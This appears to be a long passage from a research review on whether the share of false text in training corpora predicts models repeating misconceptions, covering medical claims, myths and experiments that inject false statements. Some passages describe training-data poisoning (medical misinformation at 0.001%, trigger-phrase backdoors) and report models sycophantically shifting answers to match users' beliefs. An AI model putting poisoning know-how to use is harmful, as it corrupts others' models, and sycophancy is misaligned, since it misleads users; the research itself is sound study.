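The claim that the MMR vaccine is safe and effective at preventing measles is true, but 17% of the documents in Dolma that took a side on it were opposed, largely because of personal anecdotes. Most of the documents endorsing the disputed claims came from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles. Very few came from research papers and medical encyclopedias, so a filter that favours scholarly text would probably reduce the number of endorsing documents.

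### What the models answered

Jia and colleagues asked each model two questions about each claim. One was direct, such as "Is there any evidence that chelation therapy treats cancer?" The other was phrased as if the claim were true, such as "How does chelation therapy treat cancer?" One of the researchers then classified each answer as denying the claim, supporting it or doing neither.

The four general models denied the claim in 85% of their answers to the direct questions and supported it in 10%, or about five of 48 answers. When the question assumed the claim, they denied it in 54% and supported it in 31%. The medical models supported 17% of the claims when asked directly and 27% when the question assumed them.

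Some of these answers can't have much to do with frequency. C4 predates the pandemic, and the researchers estimate it contains a single document endorsing the claim that vaccines contain microchips. Flan T5, which was trained on C4, denied the claim when asked directly, but gave a technical-sounding explanation when asked *how* vaccines contain microchips. The question had supplied the false claim and the model made up the details, which is closer to fabrication than to an imitative falsehood.

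Direct questions are a fairer test of what a model learned in training, but five supportive answers from four models leave very little variation for any count to predict.

### Which count the answers follow

To compare the predictors, Jia and colleagues gave each answer 0 points for denying the claim, 1 for being neutral and 2 for supporting it. They added the points for the two questions to give each claim a score from 0 to 4. The scores had a rank correlation of 0.28 with the endorsing share and −0.20 with the number of endorsing documents. They conclude that the share is the more reliable indicator but acknowledge that neither correlation is strong.

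They also split the claims into a lower and an upper half by each predictor and compared the average scores.

| Model | Claims split by | Lower half | Upper half |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Endorsing share | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| OLMo | Endorsing documents | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Alpaca | Endorsing share | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Alpaca | Endorsing documents | 1.33 | 0.67 |

The averages make the OLMo result look stronger than it is. With six claims in each half, OLMo scored 2 points in the lower half and 4 in the upper half, a difference that a single supportive answer could produce. Alpaca's difference is larger, with 3 points in the lower half and 9 in the upper. However, Alpaca learned to follow instructions from examples written by an OpenAI model, so some of its answers may reflect that model's training data more than RedPajama.

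Twelve claims are too few to show which predictor is better. The 95% interval around the correlation of −0.20 for endorsing documents runs from −0.69 to 0.42, and the interval around the other correlation, 0.28, is about as wide. If both correlations come from the twelve claims and the Dolma figures, the Williams test, which compares two predictors of the same outcome, gives a p-value of about 0.19, so a gap this large could easily be chance.

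The study is more informative about the endorsing count on its own, because the researchers also used similar counts to predict whether models could expand medical abbreviations. They tested 59 abbreviations with 147 meanings between them, such as "BM" for bone marrow or breast milk, and estimated how many documents used each abbreviation in each sense. OLMo's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the Dolma estimates, which is well outside the interval for endorsing documents. The number of documents endorsing a false claim therefore seems to be a much weaker predictor of whether a model will accept it. The comparison is imperfect, because so many of the claims had low scores that any correlation would be hard to detect.

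Magnet therapy and vaccine microchips each have about 330 endorsing documents in Dolma, but magnet therapy has about 170 debunking ones and microchips about 7,900. When asked directly, all the general models denied that vaccines contain microchips. None of the three with open corpora denied that magnet therapy works for arthritis, although the paper doesn't say whether this was true of both questions. In RedPajama, Alpaca's corpus, the microchip claim has more endorsing documents than magnet therapy (390 against 83). Endorsing documents and total mentions would both predict that Alpaca was more likely to accept the microchip claim, while the endorsing share correctly predicts the opposite.

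Fluoride fits the same pattern. It has the second-highest share in Dolma, and none of the three models denied that fluoridated water increases the risk of cancer. Jia and colleagues infer that a model can spread even an infrequent false claim if too little text debunks it.

Plausibility could also explain these answers. Someone who had never read about either claim would probably find it easier to believe that magnets relieve joint pain than that vaccines contain microchips. Post-training is another possible explanation. The researchers say that OLMo and Flan T5 were not tuned on specifically medical data, but general examples of good answers could still have taught the models to be careful about vaccines.

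The OLMo scores also allow a rough check of frequency matching. If OLMo had endorsed each claim with a probability equal to that claim's share in Dolma, it should have given seven or eight supportive answers out of 24. If it had always taken the more common side, it would have given six, supporting Gerson therapy, fluoride and magnet therapy both times. It scored 6 points in total, so it gave at most three supportive answers. Both predictions were too high, at least for a model after post-training. A base model might behave differently, but the study didn't test one.

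### Counting opinions by stance

Political opinions provide more examples than the medical claims do. In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025), Xu, Santosh and colleagues studied 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion and voting rights. For each case, they searched several corpora for documents by keyword. For a case on lethal injection, the search of Dolma returned 206 documents. Llama 3 70B then rated how strongly each document supported the court's decision, from 1 to 5, or marked it as unrelated. On a sample of 80 documents, these ratings had a rank correlation of 0.68 with human ratings.

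The researchers compared the average rating for each case with how often a model sided with the court in 30 answers. The correlation with Dolma was 0.63 for OLMo Instruct and 0.57 for a version of OLMo tuned only on example responses. With 32 cases, both correlations clearly differ from zero.

Xu and colleagues also surveyed at least 1,500 people on each case, so they could compare how well training text and public opinion predicted the models' answers. Most models' answers had no significant correlation with the survey. Answers from GPT-4o and both versions of OLMo matched Dolma significantly more closely than they matched the public, Democrats or Republicans. But Llama 3 70B matched Democrats (0.48) about as well as it matched RedPajama (0.53).

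The results don't show that each model reflects its own corpus specifically, because most of the models correlated significantly with Dolma, including some whose training data is unknown. The similar study by Ceron and colleagues had a weaker result for Pythia and the Pile, its only pairing with that corpus, partly because Pythia gave many invalid answers. The correlation between the Pile and Pythia's policy stances was 0.66, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.93.

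Neither study tested whether the number of supporting documents would have predicted the answers equally well, so the results don't show which predictor is better. A model trained on text containing a misconception can also learn the correct answer from textbooks and encyclopedias, and this may make its answers differ from the balance of opinion in the rest of the text.

### Frequency as a model estimates it

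*On Fact and Frequency* measures frequency without a corpus. The researchers started with 211 false statements about climate change and, for each model, kept only those it classified as false: 181 for GPT-4o, 136 for LLaMA 3 and 110 for DeepSeek-v2. They rewrote each statement in six ways that made it less certain, such as by adding "may" or "it is believed that", and asked the models to classify the new versions. About a quarter of the time, the model no longer classified the statement as false.

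The frequency of each rewritten statement was the average of five answers from the model, which was asked to "provide a number on a scale of 1-100" for how often people make a statement of that type. Models were more likely to stop calling a statement false if they had given it a higher number. For GPT-4o, each extra point multiplied the odds of this change by 1.071, so ten extra points roughly doubled them. The effect was smaller for DeepSeek-v2, at 1.049 per point, and for LLaMA 3, at 1.025. A measure of fit that is 0 for a useless predictor was 0.195 for GPT-4o but below 0.04 for the other two.

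The number is the model's own estimate, which nobody compared with training text. A model might give a statement a high number because it sounds reasonable, and fail to label it false for the same reason. The two answers would then be related even if neither depended on how often the statement appears in training data. Olmo 3's popularity rankings of people and places do partly follow its training counts, as the previous section described, so such estimates may contain some information about the corpus, although recognizing a famous name is different from estimating how often people make a particular claim.

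The wording of the statements may also explain part of the result. When a rewrite used a phrase such as "it is believed that", models stopped calling the statement false about half the time, roughly twice as often as for other rewrites. This is partly reasonable, since "some people believe the earth is flat" is true. Models might also estimate that people often make statements about what others believe. If so, these rewrites alone could produce some of the correlation, and the published regression doesn't adjust for the type of rewrite.

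The outcome also doesn't measure whether models endorse the misconceptions, because the researchers counted any response other than "false" as a change, including one that repeated the question. They also kept only the statements that each model had already rejected, which removed the ones it might have endorsed (101 of the 211 for DeepSeek-v2).

### Do models endorse the myths that people believe most?

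If what people write online reflected popular belief, and models repeated the claims most common in their training data, models should endorse the same myths as people. In *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, Koopman and Zuccon (2025) asked four models whether 50 myths from a 2009 book on popular psychology, including the 10% brain myth, were true or false. They compared the answers with those of psychology students in an earlier study.

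| Respondent | Myths endorsed |
|---|---|
| Junior psychology students | 63% |
| Senior psychology students | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22% |
| Llama 4 17B | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% |

The models clearly endorsed fewer myths than the students did, although their answers shifted when the user expressed belief or scepticism. The paper reports only totals, so it doesn't show whether models and students endorsed the same myths. GPT-4o endorsed 12 myths (24%), which could be the 12 that students believed most or the 12 they believed least. Some items are also debatable as myths, such as the statement that psychiatric labels stigmatize people and cause them harm, so answering "true" isn't always a clear mistake.

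Koopman and Zuccon suggest that the models' training data may have contained more text refuting the myths than supporting them. That would fit the idea that the share of text endorsing a myth predicts whether models repeat it, but they couldn't check without access to the training data. Post-training could also explain why the models repeated few of the myths.

Other comparisons with people have similar limits. Richter, Spitzer and colleagues found that ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek were better than people at recognizing false statements about the brain and learning, but often failed to correct the same ideas when a teacher asked a question that relied on them (*Large language models outperform humans in identifying neuromyths but show sycophantic behavior*). In an earlier survey they cite, 93% of British teachers and 96% of Dutch teachers endorsed the learning-styles myth.

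*When Machines Get It Wrong* (Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel, 2026) reports the opposite result. The researchers gave 18 myths and 10 facts about autism to 178 people in Spain and to GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, and reported error rates of 36.2% for the people and 44.8% for the models. However, their figures for individual items imply that the people were wrong only about 24% of the time. The 36.2% is closer to how often people agreed with a statement, whether true or false. If the researchers calculated the models' figure the same way, it counts agreement with true statements as error, and the comparison doesn't show that models agree with more myths than people do.

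The models in the study did better than people on the myths that screen use causes autism and that autism is a mental illness, which the researchers describe as widely debunked. They did worse on the myths that autistic people have no empathy, that their repetitive behaviours serve no purpose and that they cannot keep up with school. About 15% of the people agreed with the myths about empathy and repetitive behaviours, but 35% agreed with the one about school, making it the third most popular of the 18 myths. The models' weak points therefore don't clearly match how widely people believe each myth. The paper doesn't give the models' scores for each myth, and nobody counted how often any of them is debunked in text.

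### The missing measurements

No published study appears to have counted the passages endorsing and debunking well-known misconceptions, such as the myth that people use only 10% of their brains, in a base model's pretraining corpus and compared those counts with the model's probabilities. Jia and colleagues came closest, but they tested only twelve medical claims, used post-trained models, and didn't count text that gives the correct answer without mentioning the claim. No one seems to have compared human belief, corpus counts and model answers for the same list of myths either.

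The materials for such a study exist. The 50 psychological myths come from a book published before language models became common, so nobody chose them for being hard for a model. The students' answers are public, and Koopman and Zuccon suggest using OLMo 2. Fifty myths might still be too few. If the endorsing share again had a correlation of 0.28 with the answers, the 95% interval would run from about 0.00 to 0.52. A study would need roughly 100 myths to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of that size.

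## Training experiments that vary the amount of false text

The claims about magnet therapy and fluoride have high endorsing shares in Dolma, but they also sound plausible, so counting alone can't show why models accepted them. An experiment can separate frequency from plausibility by training two copies of a model on texts that differ only in how often they state a false claim, then asking both copies the same question. The claim's plausibility stays fixed, so any difference in the answers comes from the training text or from chance variation between training runs. Kandpal and colleagues did something similar for true facts by deleting documents. The experiments below add false statements, and most of them compare several amounts.

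### What frequency matching predicts

Frequency matching is a natural null hypothesis for these experiments, because it describes a model with no preference for the truth. If the text contains F false statements and T true ones on the same point, then

probability of the false answer = F / (F + T).

This fraction, the false share, differs from the endorsing share because its total includes true statements that never mention the misconception. If a corpus has three statements that people use 10% of their brains for every one that says they use all of it, the false share is 3/4, and a frequency-matching model gives "10%" a probability of 75%. A model that gives it 60% leans towards the truth compared with the corpus, and one that gives it 90% exaggerates the majority view.

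The example assumes that the false statements all give the same answer. If they are split equally among 5%, 10% and 20%, frequency matching gives each of these answers a probability of 25%, the same as the correct answer. The combined probability of a false answer is still 75%.

Many of the experiments start from a model that learned the correct answer in pretraining, so it is unclear whether the share of false statements should include the pretraining text. Suppose a model read 300 true statements in pretraining, and a researcher then trains it on 75 false and 25 true ones. The false share is 75% in the new text but 19% (75/400) overall.

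### Replacing true statements with false ones

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, tested training data in which 10% to 100% of the passages were false. They paired each of 52 simple facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France, with a credible false alternative, such as Marseille. They then continued pretraining four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, only on passages stating one version or the other. The passages imitated social media posts, encyclopedia entries, news, forum posts and academic prose.

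To measure what they call a model's belief, the researchers calculated

log P(correct answer) − log P(false answer).

The score is positive when the model gives the correct answer a higher probability than the false one. If a model gives Paris a probability of 60% and Marseille 20%, the score is log 3, or about 1.1. The researchers also had the models generate answers and classified each as correct, false or neither.

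| False share of the new text | Generated answers that were false |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | Over 55%, up to about 64% |

Between 25% and 35% of the answers were usually neither, and this fraction changed little with the false share. False text therefore mostly moved models from the correct answer to the false one and didn't make them vaguer. (The abstract gives the figure of over 55% for false shares from 50% upwards, but the detailed results support it only for 90% and 100%.)

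When unclear answers are excluded, the results look much like frequency matching. At a false share of 10%, the 3-billion-parameter model gave 8% false and 64% correct answers, so 11% of its clear answers were false. At 50%, the reported ranges imply that between 36% and 51% of clear answers were false.

The probabilities fit less well. Churina and colleagues report an average score, based on the first token of each answer, for the 3-billion-parameter model at the end of training. The table's prediction is the logarithm of the ratio of true to false statements.

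| False share | Score under frequency matching | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +2.2 | About +3 to +4 |
| 50% | 0 | −1.5 |
| 90% | −2.2 | −4.5 |
| 100% | No lower limit | −7.3 |

If the model matched the frequencies in its training data, a false share of 90% would make the false answer 9 times as probable as the correct one. A score of −4.5 means it was about 90 times as probable. The model favoured the majority answer more strongly than its share of the text would predict, whether that answer was true or false, and it leaned towards the false answer when true and false passages were equally common. This comparison assumes that every fact had the same mix of true and false passages, which the paper implies but doesn't show in detail. The scores also varied a lot between facts, so a few extreme ones could have pulled the average down.

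The model's preference for a given fact usually stayed the same for a long time and then switched quickly. When all the text was false, a visible shift came after about 1,000 of the 12,000 training steps. A smooth average over 52 facts can therefore hide nearly all-or-nothing switches on individual facts. For misconceptions, this would mean that the endorsing share is better at predicting roughly how many myths a model repeats than at predicting its answer about any one myth.

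After the training, the models didn't give the false answer to every form of a question. The paper gives one full example, which asks about the rubber object that hockey players hit. The training text replaced "puck" with "ball". Before the training, the model answered correctly in seven of ten question formats. At the first checkpoint where the false answer appeared, it named a ball in five formats, including the direct question and the request for a short sentence. In four others it described a disc, which is what a puck is, and in the last it gave an irrelevant answer. Correct answers also became rarer when the researchers asked their questions in Russian, but the models gave unclear answers more often than the false one.

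The training also reduced the models' general ability. On a test of common sense, the 3-billion-parameter models trained on partly or wholly false text scored 12 to 16 points lower on average than before. The narrowness of the text seems to explain most of the drop, because a model trained in the same way on true text had lost 15 to 17 points by the later checkpoints. Churina and colleagues, however, attribute the drop to the false content.

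### Scattered errors and consistent ones

Krestnikov (2026) trained models from scratch, which kept earlier knowledge from affecting the results (*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*). The training text consisted of 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a false one. The true and false solutions were equally frequent and looked alike, so only the kind of error varied.

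One of the problems is to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x, which equals 2x + 15. In the random condition, the false solution contains an arbitrary slip and might end in 2x + 11. In the consistent condition, the false solutions to all problems of the same type contain the same error. For example, if the rule is to multiply only the first term in the brackets, the answer becomes 2x + 5.

Krestnikov listed every false solution that the program generating the errors could have produced for a problem, and calculated

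correct share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(each false solution)).

A frequency-matching model scores 50% on this measure, however many possible errors there are. The more common method, comparing the correct answer with one false answer, is misleading when the errors are spread across many false answers. With 12 possible errors, a frequency-matching model would give the correct answer a probability of 50% and each error about 4%, so the correct answer would win every comparison even though the model was only matching frequencies.

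The 86-million-parameter model modestly favored correct solutions when the errors were random, giving them 59.0% of the probability. It showed no such preference when the errors followed a consistent false rule, giving correct solutions 48.8%. The small shortfall from 50% seems to come from length, since the false solutions were slightly shorter and shorter strings tend to get more probability. Among problems where the two solutions had equal length, the correct solutions got 49.3%.

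Smaller models scored below 50% with random errors, but they spread a lot of probability over strings that never appeared in training, so the low scores don't show that they preferred false solutions. A 3.5-million-parameter model trained on a similar corpus with no errors gave the correct solutions only 64% of the probability, compared with 99.7% for the 86-million-parameter model. Larger models, with up to 3.08 billion parameters, showed the same contrast between the two kinds of error. They gave the correct solutions 55% to 57% of the probability when errors were random and 49% to 51% when errors followed a consistent rule.

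Krestnikov also trained 86-million-parameter models on data with two or four random errors for each correct solution. The first row of the table shows 56.3% rather than 59.0% because it uses a broader set of problems than the main experiment.

| Random errors per correct solution | Frequency matching | Correct share | Correct share, solutions of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% | 57.3% |
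| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% | 31.4% |

Adding errors lowered the correct solution's share of the probability, but that share stayed above the prediction each time, and the gap did not shrink. With four errors per problem, the false solutions together had 64% of the probability. If the model divided this evenly among the four false solutions it had seen, each would have 16%, less than half the correct solution's share. A program that picks the most probable answer could then be right even though errors outnumber correct solutions four to one.

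A consistent error gets no such penalty. In separate runs with the smallest model, Krestnikov increased the share of solutions that followed the false rule and counted how often the model preferred the false solution to the correct one.

| False share | Problems where the model preferred the false solution |
|---|---|
| 50% | 53% |
| 60% | 72% |
| 70% | 85% |
| 80% | 90% |

A popular misconception resembles the consistent case. Those who are wrong about how much of their brain people use nearly all give the same figure, 10%. If they had made independent mistakes, some would say 3% and others 40%, and the correct answer might be the most common one even in a corpus where most statements were wrong. This could partly explain why models repeat famous myths but get right many facts that people often get wrong in different ways.

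These experiments are an imperfect comparison for misconceptions, because the false rule and the correct method each apply to thousands of problems, whereas a misconception is usually one isolated claim. Krestnikov tested something closer to factual claims by replacing names throughout Wikipedia paragraphs, for instance changing every "France" to "Japan". Models trained on an equal mix of original and altered paragraphs preferred the original in 46% to 49% of comparisons, so they again showed no preference for the truth.

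*Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) tested isolated facts more directly. After fine-tuning on two conflicting answers to the same question, GPT-2 XL gave them average probabilities of 43% and 41%. Three other models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, were just as evenly split. Frequency matching predicts an even split if the two answers were equally common in the fine-tuning text.

It isn't clear why a consistent error competes so well with the truth. Krestnikov's title refers to the idea that models favor the truth because a true system is easier to compress than a list of unrelated mistakes. But the correct share did not rise in two experiments designed to test this, and Krestnikov now treats compression as a motivation rather than a finding. The error's predictability seems to matter more. When a visible digit in the problem determined which error appeared, the correct share fell to between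 43% and 45%. The models could have moved towards the false solutions or become less certain of the correct one. One exception was a single false rule that changed only the first multiplication, where the correct share for the 86-million-parameter model was still 55.6%.

### Adding false statements to a fixed number of true ones

Tian and Rizoiu trained two small Qwen2.5 models on text with 465 true statements about the capital of each of 43 countries. For 11 of the countries, they added between 100 and 1,000 false sentences, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", without removing any true ones. As a control, they trained other copies of the models with the same number of extra sentences naming the true capital.

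They measured how strongly each model preferred the false capital to the true one, on a scale from 0 to 100%. In other runs with the same recipe, they counted how often the false capital scored higher. The shares of false statements below are calculated from the statement counts.

| False statements per country | False share | Preference for the false capital, 0.5B model | Preference for the false capital, 1.5B model | Direct questions where the false capital scored higher |
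|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18% | 17% | Not tested | Not reported |
| 500 | 52% | Not reported | 43% | 55% (both models) |
| 1,000 | 68% | 61% | 57% | 100% (both models) |

The preferences are close to the false shares or somewhat below them, which supports frequency matching better than the average scores from Churina and colleagues do. Earlier pretraining could explain the shortfall, since the models had presumably read many times that Paris is the capital of France. The two studies may differ because Churina and colleagues trained more intensively, with a learning rate at least 20 times higher and no unrelated text, which probably pushed their models further towards the majority answer. Tian and Rizoiu also used a different measure, which averaged over the tokens in each answer.

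The last column shows why researchers need to state which definition of endorsement they use. At 1,000 false statements, the models' preference for the false capital was only about 60%, but they preferred it for every fact. In another run, by contrast, with 999 false statements in total across all the countries, the probability of the false answer's first token rose from under 1% to about 13%, but neither model generated a false capital in reply to any of 55 prompts.

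False text can also change a model's scores greatly without changing which answer scores higher, so recording only the higher-scoring answer would miss the effect. With 500 false statements per country, the smaller model still scored the true capital higher for nearly half of the facts. For those facts, the ratio of the true capital's score to the false one's fell from roughly 100 million to 1.2.

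In a separate experiment, 128 false statements per fact were enough to make Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B prefer all 12 false capitals. The new text in that experiment contained no true statements about the same countries. In the experiment with smaller models, 500 false statements mixed with 465 true ones changed only about half of the models' answers. This suggests that the share of false statements matters more than their number, though the experiments also used different models and learning rates.

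### From a false answer to a wrong decision

Tian and Rizoiu then tested whether a model that gives a false answer also acts on it. They used a guessing game in which a program picks a country's capital from eight cities. The program sends the model seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities, and picks the city that best fits the answers. The rule for picking never changes, so any difference in the program's choices must come from the model's answers.

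They tested eight models, each after training on 1,000 false statements per fact. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital 95.8% to 100% of the time. In the game, the program chose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with the matched control models. The table shows four of the eight models, with the control's result before the arrow.

| Model | Preferred the false capital when asked directly | False capital chosen in the game | True capital chosen in the game |
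|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 100% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |

The game's design explains part of the gap because it corrects for occasional wrong replies. The false capital can normally win only if at least three of the four replies that distinguish it from the true one are wrong. But even on a single such question, the smallest model favoured the false capital only 42% of the time, against 27% to 29% for the controls. The direct questions closely resembled the sentences in the training text, while the game tested the same knowledge in another form.

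Training on false statements also caused mistakes unrelated to the false capital. Gemma picked the true capital 26 points less often but the false one only 10 points more often, so most of the lost choices went to other cities. When some replies fit Paris and others fit Berlin, together they can point to a third city. Quadrupling the number of statements to 4,000 raised the effect on false choices in all six models tested, but only to between 4.5 and 17.2 points.

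These results limit what a count of misconceptions could predict. Even if the endorsing share perfectly predicted whether a model says that people use only 10% of their brains, it might be a poor predictor of whether the model would recommend a course that promises to unlock the rest.

### False posts about the Australian bushfires

Tian and Rizoiu's other experiment used misinformation that people had posted on Facebook. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police said that 183 people had faced legal action, including cautions, over the fires, and that 24 of them had been charged with deliberately lighting fires.

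The researchers trained copies of a small Qwen model on 100 passages based on the false posts, on corrected versions of the same passages, or on neutral text. The false passages made up 1.76% of the training tokens. They then gave each copy 12 prompts, mostly requests for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. They did three training runs per condition, which gave 36 answers for each condition.

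| Training text | Answers asserting arrests for arson |
|---|---|
| False posts | 15 of 36 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 |
| Neutral text | 1 of 36 |

Ten of the 12 prompts never mentioned arson, and 13 of the 15 false answers came from those ten. Results varied widely by chance between training runs, with the three runs on false posts giving 5, 2 and 8 false answers out of 12. One additional run used only 25 false passages and gave 6, so the experiment shows that false posts had an effect but not that more of them had a larger effect.

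Only seven of the 15 false answers included the number 183. Others claimed 13, 18 or 133 arrests. To find out which part of the posts was responsible, the researchers wrote new passages, varying the number of people mentioned and the legal wording separately. Each row of the table covers 12 answers.

| Number stated | Legal wording | Answers asserting arrests for arson | Answers giving 183 |
|---|---|---|---|
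| 24 | Charged over alleged deliberate fires | 0% | 0% |
| 24 | Arrested for arson | 58% | 0% |
| 183 | Charged over alleged deliberate fires | 0% | 42% |
| 183 | Arrested for arson | 67% | 42% |

The models learned the story from the wording and the figure from the number, largely independently. This is another reason to search for more than the number when counting mentions of a claim. A model may also repeat the 10% myth with a different figure, as GPT-J may have done when it answered "about 20 percent".

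### A tiny share of a whole corpus

All of these experiments used large amounts of false text. Alber and colleagues tested a much smaller amount in a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, they made medical misinformation 0.001% of a model's training data, and harmful completions increased by 4.8%. The model's scores on standard language benchmarks stayed the same.

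This percentage is a share of all the training data, on every subject, so it can't be compared with a false share of 50% or 90%. Suppose accurate text about a medical treatment makes up 0.01% of a corpus. Adding misinformation about it equal to 0.001% of the corpus would make about 9% of the text on that treatment false. For a treatment that almost nobody writes about, the same amount of misinformation could easily be most of the text about it.

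Research on attacks that plant a secret trigger phrase supports the same conclusion. Tian and Rizoiu cite evidence that these attacks need a nearly constant number of documents, whatever the size of the corpus. A larger corpus doesn't dilute a made-up trigger because no other text competes with it. But a larger corpus would normally contain both more text repeating the 10% myth and more text contradicting it.

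### Differences from real misconceptions

The models in these experiments were small by current standards. Churina and colleagues tested models with up to 7 billion parameters, and Krestnikov tested models with up to about 3 billion. Tian and Rizoiu's largest model has 48 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion at a time. Within these ranges, size made no consistent difference to how readily a model adopted a false answer, but this is weak evidence about models many times larger.

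Most of the false claims were invented and contradicted facts the model had already learned. Hardly anyone writes that Berlin is the capital of France, so the new training had to override an answer that nearly all the earlier text supported. A real misconception, by contrast, is mixed with its correction in the training data from the start, and it often fits with other things people write, such as stories about psychic powers or hidden genius. These differences could make real misconceptions easier to teach than invented ones.

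Timing probably has the reverse effect. Except in Krestnikov's work, researchers who tested several doses of false text added it after pretraining, so later text could not overwrite it. The false text was also highly concentrated. At 500 and 1,000 false statements per fact, it made up about 21% and 35% of the tokens that Tian and Rizoiu's small models were trained on. By comparison, 50,000 mentions of a myth at 100 tokens each would make up less than 0.0001% of Olmo 3's pretraining text. So 1,000 false statements at the end of training can't be treated as equivalent to 1,000 mentions scattered through a corpus.

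The experiments also only partly test two of the competing predictors. Churina and colleagues kept the amount of text roughly constant, so more false passages always meant fewer true ones. Tian and Rizoiu kept the true statements constant, so adding false ones raised both the number and the share of false statements. Neither design compares, say, 900 false and 100 true statements with 90 and 10, which would show whether the number matters when the share is the same. The competing text nearly always gave the correct answer without mentioning the false one, so in the terms of the regression described earlier, the experiments varied E (endorsing mentions) and C (statements of the correct answer) but hardly varied D (debunking mentions).

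### Many experiments in one training run

Pretraining a separate model for every combination of counts would be expensive. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) show in *Train Once, Answer All* that researchers can run many experiments in a single training run. They retrained the smallest OLMo 2 model from scratch on 210 billion tokens, altering 1.8% of the text for ten unrelated experiments. They also trained three other sizes, up to 2.7 billion parameters. Five of the experiments repeated earlier studies that had each used their own training runs, and all five gave results similar to those of the earlier studies.

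In one of the new experiments, a program tested the model on some invented facts every 1,000 steps, then raised or lowered the number of passages about them to keep the model's performance on a planned course. By the end, the model answered 25% of questions about the facts correctly. Researchers could use the same method to find how many endorsing mentions it takes before a model repeats an invented misconception, and how that number changes as debunking mentions increase.

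The main risk is that one experiment affects another. Bordt and Pawelczyk tested for this by training existing models a little further on the altered text, and found that the interactions were negligible. Misconceptions might interact more than their experiments did, especially if they are about related subjects, so the test would be worth repeating.

Their results also confirm that timing matters. When they marked training passages with a faint numerical pattern, they could more easily detect those that came later in training in the finished model. Copies of test questions had less effect than in a study with a shorter training run, apparently because the model forgot some of them. The model's score rose by about one percentage point on questions that appeared four times and by 19 points on questions that appeared 144 times.

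For misconceptions, a researcher could invent 96 claims and randomly assign each to 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 endorsing mentions and, separately, to 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 debunking mentions, with six claims in each of the 16 combinations. At 100 tokens per mention, this would take about 5 million tokens, or 0.0025% of the text in Bordt and Pawelczyk's run. Random assignment would remove the link between plausibility and frequency, and would prevent endorsing and debunking mentions from rising together as they do for famous myths. Comparing combinations with the same ratio, such as 10 to 10 and 1,000 to 1,000, would show whether the total number of mentions matters when the endorsing share is fixed. The mentions should be spread evenly through the run so that the false text doesn't have the advantage of coming last.

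## How the text around a claim changes what a mention teaches

The training experiments mostly compared false statements with true ones and hardly tested debunking mentions. The corrected bushfire posts were the closest to such a test, but their effect differed too little from that of neutral text to support a firm conclusion. Training on debunking text could make a model less likely to endorse a misconception, make it more likely to, or have no effect. The sign of b₂, the coefficient for debunking mentions in the regression described earlier, represents the direction of this effect.

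### One debunking sentence, word by word

A model learns to predict each word only from the words before it. In the sentence "Many people believe that we use 10% of our brains, but this is false," the words "but this is false" therefore play no part in predicting "10% of our brains."

| Words so far | Next word | What the model can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Many people believe that we use | 10% | "10%" is a likely number here |
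| Many people believe that we use 10% of our | brains | The 10% is about brains |
| Many people believe that we use 10% of our brains, | but | A contrast often follows this claim |
| Many people believe that we use 10% of our brains, but this is | false | The claim is false |

The training penalty for a sentence is the sum of the penalties for its words. A believer might write, "Many people believe that we use 10% of our brains, and they are right." A skeptic might write, "Many people believe that we use 10% of our brains, but they are wrong." The first ten words are the same in both sentences, so they have the same effect on the model. The skeptic's correction is in the last four words, which come too late to affect the prediction of "10%".

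It is unclear how training on a sentence like "Many people believe we use 10% of our brains, but this is false" affects a model's answer to a plain question such as "What percentage of the brain do humans use?" If the model relies mainly on nearby words, the sentence strengthens the link between "we use" and "10%" and makes the model more likely to repeat the myth. If the model also takes the opening into account, it learns that "10%" follows "many people believe", which may have little effect on a question that doesn't mention what people believe. The sentence makes the answer "10%" less likely only if the effect of the word "false" carries over to a question that asks for a number. This is easier with the question "Is it true that we use 10% of our brains?", because the claim comes before the verdict, as in the debunking sentence.

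Suppose a corpus contains 100 copies each of "We use 10% of our brains", "We use all of our brains" and "It is a myth that we use 10% of our brains". A model that predicts the next word from "we use" alone will give "10%" a probability of 67%, because it follows those words in 200 of the 300 sentences. A model that also takes into account whether the sentence begins "It is a myth that" will give "10%" a probability of 50% in a plain sentence, because it appears in 100 of the 200 plain sentences. That is the same probability it would have if the corpus contained no debunking sentences, so with this model they do no harm but don't reduce the probability either.

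If the debunkers add "In fact, we use all of our brains" after each debunking sentence, "all" follows "we use" 200 times outside the myth sentences and "10%" follows it 100 times, so the second model's probability for "10%" drops to 33%. A debunking mention that gives the correct answer should therefore do more to reduce repetition of the myth than one that only rejects it.

### Negated sentences

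Older models were bad at using the word "not". Kassner and Schütze reported in 2020 that models which fill in blanks tended to complete a sentence the same way whether or not it was negated (recounted in Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2023, *Say What You Mean!*). For example, a model would complete "Birds cannot" with "fly".

Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, found a similar weakness in what newer models learn from training. They fine-tuned Llama 3 and Gemma models on invented facts, such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton", with ten wordings for each fact. Then they calculated

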